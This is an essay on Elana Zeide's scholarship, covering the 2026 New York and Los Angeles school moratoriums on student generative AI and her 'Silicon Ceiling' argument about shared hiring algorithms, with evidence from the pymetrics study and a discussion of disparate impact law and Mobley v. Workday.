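In 2017 Zeide complained that schools often adopted education technology "ad hoc", whereas the choice of a textbook could start a heated public debate. Much of generative AI's early history in American schools was also ad hoc. Los Angeles, the second-largest district, banned ChatGPT in December 2022 but was considering a more permissive policy by August 2023. In March 2024 it launched its own AI platform, Ed, which later failed (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*). The district never officially issued its AI guidelines (Hendrix, Mills Rodrigo and Karpas, 2026, *Across the US, School Districts Wrestle With Classroom AI Policy*).

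Other districts left most decisions to individual teachers, often with little help. Mills Rodrigo's *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K-12 School Year* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 60 percent of educators said their district's AI policy was unclear. In a 2026 Gallup poll, only 18 percent of teachers said administrators had given them any formal guidance on using AI tools.

On September 2, 2026, the country's two largest school districts restricted generative AI for the school year. New York City barred student-facing generative AI through eighth grade. The rule affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the district's enrollment, according to *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools* (Klein, 2026). High schools may still use a limited set of approved tools. Los Angeles barred all of its roughly 378,000 students from using generative AI on district devices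 for one year.

The pressure came from parents, teachers and students, and the reporting does not connect either decision to Zeide's work. But New York did have something like the public argument that she had found missing. In March it proposed a "stoplight" system that put almost all student use in the yellow category and let teachers decide. After a strong backlash, Chancellor Kamar Samuels admitted that the draft had "missed the mark" (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Los Angeles is a more mixed example, because parents had campaigned there too but the announcement surprised the school board (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*).

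The restrictions are also narrower than Zeide's concerns. They cover generative AI that students use, so schools could probably keep using a tutor that picks between existing videos, like the one in her example. New York placed few limits on staff, who may still use AI in ways that affect students. The AI Moratorium Coalition, which had campaigned for a two-year pause in New York, objected to this and to the lack of metrics for evaluating tools.

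Those metrics will matter when the year ends. Zeide's proposed moratorium on proctoring would last until companies showed that their products were accurate and fair, but New York's ends on a set date, whether or not companies have shown this. The city is allowing five pilots with up to 50,000 high school students. A new group that includes students, parents and educators will assess the pilots and recommend what to do next, according to the announcement that Hetzscholdt (2026) reposted in *Mayor Zohran Kwame Mamdani and Schools Chancellor Kamar H. Samuels today announced*. Unless the group decides early what would count as success, it will have trouble telling whether the tools helped.

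## Algorithms in hiring and admissions

### Trusting a bad prediction

Colleges and employers also use software to judge people, and Zeide wrote about the weaknesses of its predictions before she turned to automated teaching. Her May 2015 *Slate* essay "Algorithms Can Be Lousy Fortunetellers" discussed Crystal, an app that inferred people's personalities from their online presence and advised users how to write to them. According to Data & Society, the app's description of Zeide kept changing, and in one version she was "a quick learner" who might seem forgetful or sarcastic.

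Zeide argued that a prediction can influence even people who know it is unreliable. In a passage that Boing Boing (2015) quoted, she described Crystal's prediction that an old friend of hers did not naturally talk with her hands. The friend had little social media presence, and Crystal's stated accuracy was 49 percent. The prediction was wrong, but Zeide still searched her memory for evidence that it was right and doubted what she had observed over more than twenty years. She attributed this to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever supports an idea one already has. This is only one anecdote, but a recruiter may be easier to mislead, having no memories of the applicant to compare with the score.

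### How the Silicon Ceiling forms

In *The Silicon Ceiling*, posted in January 2023, Zeide considered what happens when many schools and employers rely on similar algorithmic tools. She calls the companies that supply them opportunity brokers. These companies screen applicants, personalize job advertisements, recommend openings to job seekers and suggest people for employers to recruit or promote.

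Zeide argues that algorithms can repeat past inequality because they learn from records that reflect it. Because a few dominant companies draw on the same data and apply similar criteria, a person who does badly with one employer is likely to do badly with the next. Online platforms also encourage recruiters to pursue the candidates with the highest predicted chance of success, and job seekers to concentrate on the openings where their own chances look best. She expects outcomes across whole industries to become less diverse over time.

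Such a pattern could last partly because employers rarely discover whom they were wrong to reject. Pauline Kim (2022), in *AI and Inequality*, compares hiring software with a spam filter. A user who finds a real message in the junk folder can correct the filter, but an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. Kim acknowledges that human decision-makers also lack this information. Software may therefore be no worse than a recruiter in this respect, though it can repeat the same mistake across far more applications.

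### Opportunities people never see

Zeide writes that this system "precludes, rather than denies" opportunity. OnLabor's *What's the Deal with Algorithmic Discrimination* gives a fitting example, a construction job advertisement that 20,000 people saw on Facebook, 87 percent of them men. Because men hold over 95 percent of construction jobs, women made up a larger share of the audience than of the workforce. Still, a woman who would have applied but never saw the advertisement received no rejection and had no reason to suspect that anything had happened.

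In Zeide's view, laws that focus on single decisions do not address sorting that takes place before anyone applies. A discrimination suit offers a remedy after the fact and usually starts with someone an employer turned down. Technological due process guarantees fair procedure, but it also requires a decision to contest.

The name recalls the glass ceiling, the unofficial barrier that keeps women and minorities out of senior jobs. Employees under a glass ceiling can usually see the jobs above them and who gets them, but people under the Silicon Ceiling may not know that a job existed or that software had evaluated them. Zeide also distinguishes her idea from the "black box" problem, in which outsiders cannot tell how an algorithm reaches its results. Publishing a résumé screener's code might solve that problem, but it would not help someone whom a recommendation system had already steered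 away from the job.

Disparate impact is a legal claim that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, such as a racial minority, without enough justification. The claim normally targets a particular practice, often at one employer. The Silicon Ceiling, by contrast, builds up across many organizations, each of which might pass a disparate impact test even though the same people lose out at all of them.

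Pauline Kim had already made some of these points in *Manipulating opportunity* (2020), which argued that federal employment law could reach the technology companies that match people with jobs, but that regulatory oversight would work better than lawsuits because discrimination is hard to identify and prove afterward. Zeide puts more weight on how disadvantage accumulates across companies. A 2024 audit by Armstrong, Liu and colleagues of race and gender bias in GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, also uses the phrase "silicon ceiling" in its title.

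### Whether shared tools reject the same people

Suppose that 10,000 people apply to the same ten employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the employers decide independently, each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being rejected by all ten, so about ten people would be rejected everywhere. If they use the same score and cutoff, all ten reject the same 5,000 people. Each employer rejects half its applicants in both cases, so an auditor who looked at only one employer would see no difference.

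Real hiring falls between these extremes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to tell the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. It then either recommended each applicant or didn't. Employers were unlikely to consider anyone without a recommendation, since the average position drew 2,404 applications.

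Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent received no recommendation at all, compared with 4 percent of those who applied to ten. If each position had independently rejected the average share of applicants, about 42 percent, only about 3 percent of people who applied to four would have been rejected by all of them. This comparison is rough because some positions are more selective than others, but Bommasani and colleagues adjusted for each position's rejection rate and still found more repeated rejection than chance would produce. They found no such excess in an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies that did not share a single screening vendor.

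Employers rarely used exactly the same model, so the likelier cause is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days and different models often weighted them similarly. One bad session could therefore count against an applicant for most of a year, like a short-lived version of the permanent record.

This supports Zeide's claim about similar criteria, but applicants were not shut out completely. When the researchers had pymetrics run 939 sampled applicants through 495 models, at least 52 models recommended each one. An applicant to related jobs would have needed about 25 applications, instead of 10, to cut the risk of total rejection below 0.1 percent. The study had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so some of the repeated rejections may have been correct. Its results may not apply to résumé screening or college admissions.

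Hedden and Raghavan (2026) raise a more basic difficulty in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. When the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves as many people unemployed as a mixture of algorithms does. If the ten employers in the illustration have 1,000 jobs between them, 9,000 applicants will not be hired either way. Even with a shared algorithm, an applicant rejected by one employer may still be hired by the next, because the first employer's favorites have left the pool. The same reasoning applies to a fixed number of college places.

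Zeide therefore cannot show by counting rejections alone that shared tools put more people out of work. She can still object to who misses out. Hedden and Raghavan accept that shared and mixed systems will probably exclude different people, and that a shared algorithm is more dangerous if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group. Under other assumptions, a mixed system is more likely to shut out a whole group, and they do not think either set of assumptions is obviously more realistic. Their argument also weakens the case for adding more vendors as a remedy. If rival vendors all learn from similar data, as Zeide believes, adding more may not change who gets rejected.

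### Compared with human recruiters

The pymetrics data also bear on Zeide's premise that algorithms reproduce past inequality. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, uses a four-fifths rule to check for "adverse impact." A group's selection rate raises concern if it is less than 80 percent of the rate for the most selected group and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

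The result changed when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, as the federal guidelines require. About 11 percent of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants. These disparities occurred even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model and the games contain no names or other obvious signs of race. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but its guidance appears to let vendors merge data from many employers, which could hide adverse impact in individual positions.

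None of this proves that recruiters would have been fairer. The experiment with fictitious applications found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7 percent of positions, but that figure is not comparable with the pymetrics one, because the experiment gave employers equally appealing résumés, while the pymetrics study compared real applicants who may have differed in other ways. Direct comparisons have had mixed results. Bommasani and colleagues cite Cowgill (2020) and Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) as evidence that following an algorithm's recommendations can lead employers to better or less conventional candidates. They also cite Bursell and Roumbanis (2024), who found that people who worked with algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people who decided alone. Zeide's argument does not depend on algorithms being worse than the average recruiter, because different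 recruiters have different biases and an applicant can hope to meet a better one.

### The retreat from disparate impact

Disparate impact is the main legal tool against unintended bias, and the federal government is abandoning it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate its use "to the maximum degree possible". In December 2025, the Justice Department removed it from its regulations under Title VI, the civil rights law for organizations that receive federal money, which covers admissions at most colleges. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) explains that a 2001 Supreme Court decision had already stopped individuals from bringing these claims under Title VI, so they depended on agencies to act.

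Employment law has changed less. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines were unconstitutional, partly because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. The opinion does not bind courts, and private plaintiffs can still sue, according to AGG's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate-Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*. But Banks and colleagues warn that, under the Supreme Court's recent decisions on race, an employer that retrains a screening model to narrow a racial gap could also face a discrimination claim.

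The most important private case is *Mobley v. Workday*. The plaintiff applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, which sells human resources software, and was rejected every time, once in less than an hour. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. He does not claim that Workday was his prospective employer, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), but in 2024 the court let him proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of employers. The EEOC supported him at that stage (before the change in policy), according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

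In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of a nationwide group that may include millions of applicants. Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, a position that two federal appeals courts have taken, as HR Dive reported. The judge disagreed, and in June she also let the California claims continue. On July 6 she refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. These rulings let the case continue but do not decide whether Workday discriminated, and a later appeal could still end the age claim.

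*Mobley* suggests that existing law can reach an opportunity broker whose software serves many employers. Kim and Eisler (2026) go further in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, arguing that disparate impact law is better suited to algorithms than to human decision-makers. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected a class action against Wal-Mart because thousands of managers had used their own discretion, so the plaintiffs could not identify a common practice. The judge in *Mobley*, by contrast, saw Workday's system as a "unified policy". Plaintiffs can also rerun an algorithm with different inputs and test a fairer alternative. Kim and Eisler cite a 2025 study by Jiafu An and colleagues in which language models scored about 361,000 résumés and produced consistent racial and gender disparities.

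On this account, plaintiffs mainly lack information, since they often do not know that an algorithm screened them and cannot see how it treated everyone else. This is a strong reply to the view that civil rights law is out of date, but it answers only part of Zeide's argument. Kim and Eisler limit their claim to disparities between protected groups and set aside harms that come from algorithms producing the same results everywhere. The *Mobley* plaintiff also knew that he had applied and been rejected, so Zeide would say that the system denied him opportunities, but the woman who never saw the construction job still has no obvious case. Government agencies can sometimes act for people in her position, as when the Justice Department reached a settlement with Meta in 2022 over allegations of discriminatory housing advertisements. Under the 2025 order, however, federal agencies are less likely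 to bring such cases on a disparate impact theory.

### What reform would require

In her abstract, Zeide calls for new ways of thinking about harm and for "structural reforms", without naming any. According to her Silicon Flatirons biography, her work favors rules that promote transparency, accountability and "structural equity". These goals leave open what opportunity brokers would have to disclose, who would check it, and how much similarity between employers' tools would be too much.

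Other scholars have proposed measures that could fill some of these gaps. Kim and Eisler want courts to let testers sue after sending fictitious profiles through hiring systems. They would also require employers to report results by protected group and give regulators a right to audit total outcomes without seeing source code. Testers seem the most useful for detecting preclusion, because they could compare which advertisements two similar profiles receive, whereas reports on applicants would miss anyone who never applied. The philosopher Kathleen Creel has proposed that individual employers add some randomness to their screening to counter sameness.

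To find out whether the same people are rejected everywhere, regulators would need to track individuals across employers. The EEOC's existing workforce reports contain only anonymous totals, so Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies get data from the vendors. This would give the government linked records of people's job rejections, which also raises a privacy problem. Where privacy concerns prevent linking records, they suggest using national surveys to monitor unemployment and the length of job searches, although these surveys could not show which vendor's software had screened anyone out.
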